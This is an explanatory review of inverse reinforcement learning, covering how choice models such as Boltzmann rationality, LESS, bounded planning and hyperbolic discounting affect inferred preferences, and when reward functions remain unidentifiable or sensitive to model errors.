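Researchers who study choice models have long asked whether three similar doors should attract more people than one. In the psychologist Duncan Luce's theory, each option has a desirability, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total desirability. Setting desirability to the exponential of reward gives the Boltzmann formula. The economist Gérard Debreu and others have pointed out that adding a copy of an option then takes probability away from all the others, which is known as the duplicates problem.

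Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) argue in *LESS is More* that the problem is serious for robots that learn from people's movements. Robotics researchers often apply the Boltzmann formula to whole paths, so that a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. If two equally good paths lead round an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right, each has a probability of 0.5. Adding two near copies of the right-hand path cuts the probability of going left to 0.25. Real movements form a continuum, so every path has near copies, and some kinds of path have many more than others.

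Their alternative, LESS, divides each path's weight by its similarity to everything else on offer:

P(path) ∝ exp(reward of path) / (total similarity of the path to all available paths)

Similarity is highest for paths with identical features, such as length or distance from the obstacle, and falls along a bell curve as the features diverge. Three identical paths each keep a third of their weight, so together they count as one option.

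An online experiment tested the prediction on 77 people. One group chose between a left and a right path around an obstacle on a grid, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same grid with two extra paths on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one, though 37 people are too few to show that LESS is accurate. The second group also tended to favour one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicts.

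To see how this affects inferred preferences, Bobu and colleagues simulated 1,200 sets of demonstrations under each choice rule. The observer gave the true reward function a higher posterior probability when it assumed the rule the demonstrator was using. LESS did worse than Boltzmann on Boltzmann demonstrators, so it is an improvement only to the extent that people group similar options.

A Boltzmann observer learns too little from a path with many similar alternatives, because those equally good alternatives make the chosen path look improbable under the true reward. It also learns too much from an unusual path. In one set of simulated demonstrations, most paths kept away from two obstacles, but two paths went closer to the bottom one. Those two had more similar alternatives, so the Boltzmann observer gave them little weight and confidently inferred that the demonstrator wanted to avoid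 both obstacles. The LESS observer also left open the possibility that the demonstrator didn't mind the bottom one. The Boltzmann observer's inference happened to be right, but it could have been confidently wrong if the two exceptions had been the unusual paths.

The difference was smaller with real people. Twelve volunteers guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. Nobody can list every path an arm might take, so the observer compares the demonstration with a random sample of paths. In the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers from one sample to another when the samples contained 10 to 100 paths. With 300 or more, the two models were equally consistent. The researchers couldn't check whether the answers were also accurate, because they didn't know the volunteers' true reward functions.

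### Agents that don't plan far enough ahead

Random slips poorly describe how someone locks himself out of his house, because he carries out every step as he intended but his plan leaves out the keys. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a planning model for such errors, based on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' agent, which plans as it goes. Each time the agent replans, it draws a random search budget that limits how many possibilities it considers. It can also slip while carrying out a plan, or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

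In one puzzle, an agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. Instead of collecting two more keys first, the agent uses the one it has on the first door and gets stuck at the second. People watching the animation recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, even though they could see that the agent would never reach it. A Boltzmann observer instead lowers the probability of the red gem when the door opens. This observer assumes that the agent has worked out the consequences of every action, and such an agent would hardly ever waste the key if it wanted the red gem. The yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key, gains the most probability.

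Confused goals cause a similar problem. In another task, the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. It wants to spell "pear" but stacks "paer". People guess "pear" straight away. The Boltzmann observer gives a higher probability to words like "reap" than to "pear", because they take fewer moves to reach from "paer".

Across 16 animations of each kind, the full model's inferences correlated with people's average judgements at 0.87 in the gem puzzles (18 people) and 0.86 in the word puzzles (27 people). It was the best model overall in both, but the Boltzmann model did slightly better when the agent in the gem puzzles took only a few false steps. The Boltzmann model also did well on short-sighted plans in the word puzzles, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, so random slips explained them well enough. It fails mainly when a mistake is long, deliberate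 or irreversible.

The observer can also treat the amount of planning as unknown. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a method for inferring both what each person wants and how long they search. It was tested on inferring where people were heading from their routes, inferring what they meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. It matched or outperformed Boltzmann models on all three tasks. The inferred search budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, so they seem to capture something real about the people.

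Someone can also search in the right direction and still miss a rare outcome. Evans and colleagues give the example of John, who chooses a spectacular mountain over a smaller one despite a small risk of disaster. An observer who assumes John weighs the risk correctly must infer that the spectacular mountain is worth the risk to him. But John may judge a climb by imagining a few ways it could go. If the risk is 1 in 100 and he imagines 20 climbs, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of them ends in disaster. His choice is then much weaker evidence that he would accept the risk if he thought about it.

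### Preferences that change as the moment approaches

Some mistakes depend on when a reward arrives. The discount factor γ multiplies a reward's value by the same amount for every step of delay, so a person who prefers one future reward to another will still prefer it when the time comes. But psychologists have found that people's preferences often reverse. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this by dividing the value of a reward at delay t by 1 + kt, where k sets how strongly the person discounts. With k = 1 per day, the person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But they prefer $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 now, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. After 30 days have passed, they switch to the $100.

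The discounting formula alone doesn't specify how a person like this deals with her future self. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates the problem with a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising on the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit on the step after that has a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so she wants to buy the membership and use it. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she would rather go home.

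Her behaviour depends on which of three kinds of planner she is. A *resolute* planner keeps to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* planner buys the membership expecting to exercise, then goes home instead. A *sophisticated* planner foresees that she won't go, so she doesn't buy the membership.

An observer has to run this backwards. Suppose he knows the two costs and wants to infer the size of the benefit. Leaving out random slips, the possible answers are:

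| Planning model | She stays at home | She buys but never exercises | She buys and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | Below 17 | Impossible | Above 17 |
| Hyperbolic, resolute | Below 27 | Impossible | Above 27 |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Below 27 | Between 27 and 32 | Above 32 |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Below 32 | Impossible | Above 32 |

A sophisticated woman who values the benefit at 30 stays at home, and an observer who assumes no discounting concludes that she values it at less than 17. If she is naive and wastes the fee, only an observer who assumes naivety can infer the benefit quite precisely from her behaviour. An observer who assumes one of the other models would have to conclude that she made a mistake or wanted the membership card for some other reason.

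### The doughnut shop and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues put this kind of agent into the Bayesian calculation. In the notation used so far, their planning model is:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β × EU(s, a, d))

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

EU is the expected utility of an action, and d is how many steps in the future the agent would take it. The next state is s′, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. Naive and Sophisticated agents differ only in how they predict a′. The Naive agent predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1, as if her future self will weigh the rewards as she does now. The Sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0, the delay she will use when she gets there.

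The example is set in a small neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. Each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is tempting at the door and disappointing afterwards. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. Her path makes sense if she is Naive and prefers the café from a distance. Beth has similar preferences but is Sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop.

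The observer doesn't know which kind of agent he is watching, so he infers the type (one that doesn't discount, Naive or Sophisticated) together with the rewards, beliefs, β and k. Assuming Alice knows the area, the posterior leaves two explanations for her path. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is Naive and the café is worth more to her than the doughnuts, but not so much more that she would have resisted them. Beth's detour also limits how much she can like the café, given how steeply she discounts. If she barely liked it, she would have gone straight for a doughnut, and if she liked it enough to withstand any temptation, she wouldn't have needed the detour.

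In three episodes, the same agent ends up at the doughnut chain twice and takes Beth's detour to the café once. An observer who counts visits, or who assumes only random noise, infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the detour as chance. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. An agent with that preference could still have given in to temptation on both doughnut visits, whereas a preference for doughnuts can't explain a long walk to avoid them. The probability rises if the prior makes very noisy agents less likely, because noise is the main competing explanation of the detour.

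A posterior of 0.59 only weakly supports the café. But changing the planning model has reversed the conclusion about which restaurant the agent probably prefers, even though the data are the same.

#### Do people make the same inferences?

The researchers compared the model with human judgement in three experiments. In one, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's, after two earlier episodes in which the agent had gone efficiently to the café. The participants knew that the agent was familiar with the area, and rated four explanations of the path from 1 to 3. They rated explanations about giving in to temptation highest for Alice's path and explanations about avoiding it highest for Beth's, above alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

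People were less inclined to mention temptation without that background. Another 71 people saw one of the paths without the earlier episodes or any assurance that the agent knew which places were open, and wrote their own explanations. They more often suggested a false belief, such as not knowing about the nearer doughnut shop, or a plain preference, such as liking one branch more than the other. The model also ranks these above temptation, which requires the rewards to fall within a narrow range. Its results matched people's on the three most common kinds of explanation, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories and the last was "other".

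Fifty people saw the three episodes and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. Of these, 54 per cent chose the café, close to the model's 0.59. The reported margin of error is 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. The data are stronger evidence that people don't simply count visits than that they favour the café. Evans and colleagues want future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

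### Nine days of procrastination

Temptation can mislead an observer even when the agent only delays a task and never chooses a tempting option over a competing goal. In an essay on inverse reinforcement learning with wrong models, Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to do a tedious task such as writing a paper. She receives −1 for working and a reward R for finishing, and finishing later is very slightly worse. She waits until the last day to do the task.

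The essay compares two observers who try to infer R. One assumes that Alice plans optimally except for random noise, and the other allows that she may be a hyperbolic discounter. Both also infer how noisy she is. After Alice has waited six days, the observer who assumes optimality is very confident that R is less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't think the task is worth doing. The observer who allows for discounting never becomes confident of this.

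A simplified version, with β fixed at 2 and the small penalty for lateness left out, shows where the confidence comes from. Suppose R is either 3 or 0. If R is 3, working today and working tomorrow are worth the same, so a Boltzmann-rational Alice waits half the time, and the probability that she waits six days running is 0.016. If R is 0, working would leave her 1 worse off than waiting, so she waits with probability 0.88 each day, which gives 0.47 for the six days. With equal priors, the posterior probability that she doesn't care is then 0.97. It is this high because each day of delay counts as separate evidence, although a single tendency to put things off would explain all six.

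When Alice does the work on day nine, the first observer's estimate of R, which had been confident but wrong, jumps back to roughly where it started. He now explains the whole sequence as very noisy behaviour, from which he can learn almost nothing about what she wants. A longer deadline would widen the gap between the two observers further.

But procrastination isn't always a sign of temptation. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who finds a task more burdensome on some days than others. She may sensibly wait for an easier day, and she becomes more likely to act as the deadline approaches. In one example, a perfectly consistent person has five periods to finish a task, and her payoff from doing it varies at random with a uniform distribution. An analyst knows the mean and spread of the payoffs and the exact probability that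 she finishes in each period, but has to guess the shape of the distribution. He estimates her *present-bias factor*, the number by which she multiplies all future rewards relative to immediate ones. Its true value is 1.

| Assumed shape of the random payoffs | Estimated present-bias factor |
|---|---|
| Uniform (correct) | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.82 |
| Logistic | 0.76 |
| Laplace | 0.63–0.64 |
| Extreme value | 0.56–0.57 |

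With an extreme-value distribution, which applied economists often assume for convenience, the analyst concludes that she cares little more than half as much about the future as about the present. Changing the distribution of the hidden influences barely affected the results in Jern and colleagues' candy experiment, but here it leads the analyst to infer a bias that doesn't exist. An observer who allows for discounting therefore avoids overlooking a real bias but risks inferring a false one, and completion times may not be enough to tell him whether the bias is real.

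Allowing for more noise doesn't solve the problem either, because the observer has to know which way people tend to err to correct for their mistakes, and random errors are equally likely in both directions. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019) gives the example of a graduate student who loses sleep over a deadline and then misses it. Anyone who knows about the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long things take, infers that the student wanted to finish on time. But under a model with only random errors, the student might equally have overestimated the time required and wanted to finish even later.

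### What the agent knew and what it could do

All these models also contain assumptions about the agent's situation. Steinhardt and Evans point out that an observer can have the right theory of choice and still be wrong about what information the agent had. Someone who takes a drug that doesn't work may believe that it does, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want the side effects. Each explanation implies a different preference. Similarly, a program that monitors keystrokes may infer that someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password has the goal of resetting passwords. Adding uncertainty about the world to the planning model doesn't easily fix this, because people forget some strings of characters and not others.

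Mistakes about the available actions have similar effects. If an observer wrongly believes that an agent could have done something, he may infer that the agent strongly preferred not to do it. A woman who never takes the stairs may seem to love lifts, when in fact she can't climb stairs. Even deciding what counts as an action involves a planning model. When a pilot hits an attacker by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is evidence of what the pilot values. Software that labels actions in a video will either count the blow as an action or leave it out before any preferences are inferred.

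Sometimes the person knows more than the observer. Benac and colleagues describe doctors who give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records don't include blood pressure. Standard inverse reinforcement learning then suggests that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time, when in fact every patient got the right treatment. A Boltzmann observer would infer a modest preference for B, with β times the difference in value equal to log 3, about 1.1.

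Their method measures how much missing information it would take to make the recorded decisions look optimal. It works in two stages:

1. Fit one reward function to all the records, as in standard inverse reinforcement learning.
2. Keep that reward function fixed, and find the smallest adjustments to it, separately for each patient or each run of a task, that make the remaining decisions look right.

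The researchers measure potentially missing information by the total size of the adjustments, averaged over patients or runs. They penalise large adjustments because, with enough of them, the method could explain any behaviour.

The researchers first tested the adjustment on simulated navigation tasks where they knew what information was missing. The observer saw the agent's position, but not the signal telling the agent to turn left or right. With one signal and one turn, standard inverse reinforcement learning predicted 67.9 per cent of the actions near the turn, and the adjusted version predicted 99.6 per cent. The average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when one signal controlled two turns, and 2.7 when two independent signals controlled them. The adjustment therefore grew with the amount of hidden information, not the number of decisions that information affected. In a simulated cancer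 treatment, it rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

They then applied the method to real records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care:

| Information given to the observer | Decisions matched by standard method | Decisions matched after adjustment | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and features that predict little | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
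| All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding relevant measurements more than halved the size of the adjustments, while adding irrelevant ones hardly changed it, as expected if the adjustments measure missing information. The improvement in matched decisions is less impressive than it looks, because the method fits each patient's adjustments to the same decisions it then explains.

An average adjustment of 5.63 remains when all the recorded features are included. It might reflect things that doctors noticed at the bedside but never wrote down, or real mistakes. Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors acted almost optimally, so they attribute this adjustment to missing information. An observer who trusted the records more than the doctors would attribute it to error.

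## What stays ambiguous even when the planning model is right?

Suppose the observer knows how the agent plans, what it believes and what it can do, and has watched long enough to know its whole policy. Several reward functions may still fit. This is called *partial identifiability*. Under the same planning model, these reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so observing more of that behaviour can't tell them apart.

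In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) use a counting argument to show how much freedom remains. In a world with ten states and four actions per state, a reward function that depends on the state and the action has 40 numbers. The policy has 40 probabilities, but the four in each state must sum to one, so only 30 are independent. That leaves ten numbers free, one for each state.

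For an agent that follows the maximum causal entropy model, they prove that the observer can choose those ten numbers however he likes. He gives each state any value V, and this formula returns a reward function that produces the observed policy:

R(s, a) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × (expected V of the next state)

If the observer sets the value V of every state to zero, the reward for an action is just the logarithm of its probability. A woman who goes north nine times in ten and east otherwise then gets a reward of −0.11 for going north and −2.30 for going east, and doesn't care where either leads. So even a policy that looks purposeful could belong to an agent that chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Behaviour depends on the sum of immediate reward and expected later reward, and the observer can't tell from one policy how to divide that sum.

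### Three changes that behaviour can hide

A man can walk home from work by the road in one step or through a park in two. His reward is 1 for taking the road, 0 for entering the park and 2 for getting home from the park. With γ = 0.9, the road is worth 1 and the park route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

*Positive scaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the man's rewards makes the routes worth 2 and 3.6, but an optimal agent still chooses the park. A Boltzmann-rational man with β = 2 would choose it 83 per cent of the time before the doubling and 96 per cent afterwards, so an observer who knows β can detect the change.

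*Potential shaping* moves reward between earlier and later steps. It gives each state a number Φ, called its potential, and changes the reward for each transition to:

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the park has a potential of −10 and the office and home have a potential of 0, the reward for entering the park becomes −9 and the reward for getting home from it becomes 2 + 10 = 12. The park route is still worth −9 + 0.9 × 12 = 1.8. Under the original rewards the man doesn't mind entering the park, but under the new ones he hates entering it and loves getting home from it. His behaviour is the same because the potentials cancel along any path, except for the potential of the state where he starts, so the value of every action available there changes by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case in which all states have the same potential.

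*Redistribution* changes how much reward each possible next state brings, while keeping the expected reward of the action the same. A woman who joins the bakery's queue has a 0.8 probability of getting a coffee before her break ends. If nothing later in her day depends on whether she gets one, these three reward functions give her the same reason to join:

| What she wants | Reward if she gets coffee | Reward if she doesn't | Expected reward |
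|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Time in the queue | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| To leave without coffee | 0 | 20 | 4 |

Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for a transition that never happens. If nobody ever hands her a free coffee, her behaviour is compatible with any reward for receiving one.

### What each planning model leaves open

Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which changes to the reward function leave behaviour the same under each of the standard planning models. The table is for an observer who knows how random the agent's choices are.

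| Change to the reward function | Optimal agent | Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling | Hidden | Detectable |
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden |
| Redistribution among next states | Hidden | Hidden |
| Other changes that keep the same actions best | Hidden | Detectable |

The last row is the main reason an optimal agent reveals less. Suppose the man can also take a bus, which is worth 0.5 to him. If he is optimal, he walks through the park every day, and the observer learns only that the road and the bus are each worth less than 1.8. If he is Boltzmann-rational with β = 2, he takes the park on 78 per cent of days, the road on 16 per cent and the bus on 6 per cent. Because he sometimes takes a worse route by mistake, the observer can work out from these frequencies that the park is worth 0.8 more than the road, and the road 0.5 more than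 the bus.

Even the left column assumes that an optimal agent with several equally good actions uses all of them. If the agent may pick just one, the observer can't tell whether the actions the agent never takes are worse or equally good. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward of zero everywhere then fits any behaviour, because it makes every policy optimal.

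### Why the posterior stops narrowing

If two reward functions produce the same policy, they give every sequence of actions the same likelihood. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that watching a Boltzmann-rational agent could never distinguish them. In Bayes' rule, the equal likelihoods cancel:

P(R₁ | actions) / P(R₂ | actions) = P(R₁) / P(R₂)

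Say the observer gives a prior probability of 0.6 to the man's original reward function, 0.2 to the shaped version in which he hates entering the park, and 0.2 to a third under which the road is worth 0.8 more than the park. The observer then watches 100 trips without the bus, and the man goes through the park on 83 of them. This practically eliminates the third reward function, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25, where they will still be after a million trips.

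The observer's three-to-one preference for the original reward function comes entirely from his prior. The observer may have a good reason for it, such as expecting that people generally don't have large likes and dislikes that happen to cancel. But if this man hates the park and looks forward to something at home, the observer will never find out by watching him choose between the same routes.

### When the ambiguity matters

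For some purposes, it makes no difference which of the remaining reward functions is true. A reward function's *policy ordering* ranks all policies by their expected total discounted reward. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions have the same policy ordering in a given environment exactly when they differ only by scaling, potential shaping and redistribution. If the agent is Boltzmann-rational or follows the maximum causal entropy model, all the reward functions that fit its policy therefore rank policies identically. The observer can use any of them to find the agent's best policy or to compare two imperfect policies. If the agent is instead optimal and uses all its best actions, the observer can find the best policies but generally can't rank the rest.

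This guarantee applies only while the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. Suppose the observer uses the man's inferred reward function to plan with γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9. Under the original reward function, the park route is worth 1.6, still more than the road. Under the shaped one, it is worth −9 + 0.8 × 12 = 0.6, so the road is better. A smaller change in the discount factor can have the same effect if the potential is larger in magnitude. With a potential of −100 for the park, lowering γ from 0.9 to 0.89 is enough to make the road look better.

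Potential shaping with the right discount factor does no harm when only the transition probabilities change, because the potentials cancel along any path, but redistribution does. If the bakery hires another assistant and the chance of getting a coffee rises to 0.95, joining the queue is worth 4.75 to the woman who wants coffee, 4 to the one who likes the queue, and 1 to the one who wants to leave without coffee. If each could instead spend her break on a bench, for a reward of 3, the first two would still join the queue and the third would choose the bench.

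In an example from Skalse and Abate, the true and inferred preferences can become exact opposites. An agent moves around a slippery grid. When it tries to step right, it is equally likely to move straight right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Other steps slip in the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any of the three rightward moves, while another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for trying to go right. With the signs reversed for leftward moves, they produce the same policy. Once the agent no longer slips, it does best by going right under the first reward function and left under the second.

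They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, some of the reward functions that fit the old behaviour will rank policies in opposite ways in the new environment. The same is true of any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions never affect where it goes. An observer who had the dynamics or the discount factor slightly wrong from the start faces the same problem. These are worst-case results, and a Bayesian observer's prior may give the extreme reward functions very little probability. In that case the inferred preferences may well transfer, though how reliably they do so depends on the prior.

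Helping someone often means changing their environment. If an assistant brings the woman a coffee at her desk, she no longer has to queue for it. Whether this pleases her depends on the distinction that her behaviour at the bakery didn't reveal.

The observer could reduce the ambiguity by considering only reward functions that ignore the next state. This rules out redistribution by itself, but potential shaping can still operate through the expected potential of the next state. The ten free numbers in the counting example come from this kind of shaping. The restriction also helps only if the true reward function satisfies it. The woman who wants coffee has a reward that depends on what happens next, so the restriction would exclude her true reward function and leave the observer thinking that she likes queues.

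### Watching the same agent in different environments

Observing an agent after a change of environment can distinguish two reward functions if they predict different behaviour there. In the park example, suppose another man has the same rewards and β but a discount factor of 0.8. The original reward function predicts that he will take the park 77 per cent of the time, and the shaped one predicts 31 per cent. Observing a few dozen of his trips would probably show which is right.

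Amin and Singh illustrate the idea with a maze in which an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, y, and pass through y whenever this doesn't make the trip longer. The observer can find out which is true by moving the walls. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. In a third, x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, and the agent goes to y, which limits how much more x can be worth than y.

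For an observer who can design any environment he likes, Amin and Singh give a procedure that recovers an optimal agent's whole reward function, provided that it depends only on the state and isn't the same everywhere:

1. Pair up the states and let the agent choose between staying in one and moving to the other. Keep the preferred state from each pair, pair up the winners in a new environment, and continue until only the best state is left. Find the worst state in the same way.
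2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjust the odds, halving the range of possible values each time, until staying and gambling are about equally attractive.

The odds in the second step show where each state's reward lies between the worst and the best. The observer can test many states in one environment, so about 21 environments are enough to estimate the rewards of 100 states to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. No experiment can determine the scale of the rewards or a constant added to all of them, but neither affects how an optimal agent behaves in any environment.

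Amin and Singh regard so much control as unrealistic, so they also studied an observer who can only add and remove walls. In simulated mazes of 100 squares, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, the largest error in a square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best combination of maze and method they tried. When using several mazes, they choose each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible, even if the response is the least informative one. They prove that this method needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible strategy.

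If an agent's choices are partly random in a known way, observing it in two environments can be enough to identify its rewards up to an added constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for the maximum causal entropy model. The policy in each environment leaves one free number per state, but the discount factor and the transition probabilities determine how those numbers enter the reward function. If these differ enough between the environments, the only change to the rewards that fits both policies is adding the same constant to all of them.

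Observing an agent in two environments does not always determine its rewards. The man on his way home has a choice only at the office, so observing him at two discount factors gives just two probabilities, too few to determine all his rewards. If the two environments barely differ, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred rewards. Combining observations from two environments also assumes that the agent wants the same things in both.

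An observer who only needs to predict behaviour in new environments does not have to determine the rewards fully. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a weaker condition under which the inferred rewards carry over to unknown environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses several tasks to resolve the ambiguity, also with the aim of generalising to new tasks.

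### Choosing which environments to use

Demonstrations can be hard to collect, so it helps to know which environments will reveal the most about an expert's rewards. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner that repeatedly picks an environment from a fixed list and watches an expert act there. To their knowledge, theirs is the first method of this kind with a guarantee on how many demonstrations the learner needs to infer rewards that transfer.

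The learner first goes through all the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the rewards. It then repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information. To find it, the learner calculates how strongly the expert's behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the reward function, and compares this with what earlier demonstrations have established. Potential shaping does not change the expert's behaviour, so when the learner assesses an environment, it does not count the part of the reward function that shaping makes impossible to infer there.

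Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, doubling the total number of demonstrations roughly halves their upper bound on the loss from using the inferred rewards, even in the worst environment on the list. A longer list may require a longer warm-up but doesn't slow this rate. An environment that isn't on the list may bring a further loss from aspects of the reward function that none of the listed environments reveal, and more demonstrations in the listed environments won't reduce that loss.

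In one set of simulations, the researchers gave each method 100 demonstrations and tested the results in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the highest loss in any of these environments, multiplied by 100. In some training sets, all the environments were about equally different from one another, while in others some were much more distinctive than the rest.

| Method | Evenly different environments | Unevenly different environments |
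|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inferred from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behaviour copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from using several environments rather than one, and choosing them carefully adds little. In the second column, the choice matters much more. In the last two rows, a reward function inferred from one environment did worse in new ones than a direct copy of the expert's behaviour, which does not fit the usual argument that rewards transfer better than habits.

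The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a test with 100 mazes, where active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up, which the guarantee covers, caught up after about 60. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In these mazes the expert wanders at random, which shows that the squares it can reach are all worth the same.

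These were small simulated worlds, and the experts followed the maximum causal entropy model with a degree of randomness that was given to the learner. If the learner is given the wrong degree of randomness, the guarantee still holds, but with an extra error proportional to how far the expert's behaviour falls short of optimal under the model.

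## How large an error can a slightly wrong planning model cause?

No observer has exactly the right planning model of a person. Advances in psychology should improve the inferences if a nearly right model gives nearly right preferences, but an observer has little reason to trust any model of people if a tiny error can ruin the result. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) argues that errors in the inferred rewards usually stay in proportion to errors in the model. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the rewards. Both papers prove their theorems, which don't contradict each other because they cover different sets of reward functions and use different measures of error.

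### A tiny bias in the worst possible place

Hong and colleagues study an observer who picks the reward function that makes the recorded actions most probable. With a uniform prior, this choice is the peak of the posterior. The reward function has one or more unknown parameters, written θ. The observer's error is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

Their first theorem shows that an arbitrarily small error in the planning model can cause a large error in the inferred parameters. For any task with continuous actions, any record of behaviour and any assumed planning model, there is a possible demonstrator whose policy is as close to the model as one likes, but for whom the squared error in the inferred parameters is more than half its largest possible value. Every recorded action is also the one this demonstrator was most likely to take.

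Their example amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. She prefers low settings if θ is near 0 and high settings if it is near 1. The observer assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, which is true unless θ is below 0.001. In that case, she wildly overvalues a narrow range of settings next to 1. The observer sees her set the dial to 1 and infers that θ is about 1, when it is about 0. The range can be so narrow that she rarely chooses a setting in it, so her policy hardly differs from the assumed one.

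Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice. It requires the bias to fall on exactly the recorded actions, while almost identical actions remain improbable. A longer record of the same woman would also correct the mistake, because most of her settings would be low.

Statisticians have found a similar contrast in Bayesian inference more generally. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Houman Owhadi and others, which showed that two similar models can lead to opposite conclusions, and a 2020 paper by Björn Sprungk, which showed that inference is stable when the distance between models is measured differently.

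### When the error stays in proportion

The main result of Hong and colleagues is a limit on the average error:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed policies

The divergence in each state is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the person takes. It is zero if the two policies agree. The formula compares the policies only at the true θ and gives more weight to states the person visits more often.

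The number c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of θ, to curve downwards by at least c everywhere. When c is large, the behaviour quickly becomes improbable as θ moves away from its best value, so only a narrow range of θ fits the behaviour well.

Suppose a woman chooses between a café and a bakery every day, and θ is how much more she values the café. The true θ is 1. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model predicts that she goes to the café 73 per cent of the time, but because of some bias she goes 80 per cent of the time. The divergence is 0.013. If the observer knows that θ lies between −2 and 2, c is 0.105, and the formula bounds the error at about 0.5. The observer infers a θ of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, an error of 0.39.

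If θ could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066, and the formula allows an error of almost 2. The guarantee is weakest for people whose choices are most consistent. Someone with a very large θ goes to the café nearly every day, so it is hard to tell from her choices how much more she likes it.

Log-concavity is plausible in simple cases. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. But Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a grid of nine squares, where going up from the centre is the best move if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees someone go up has evidence for both a low θ and a high one, and a small error in the model could shift the estimate from one to the other.

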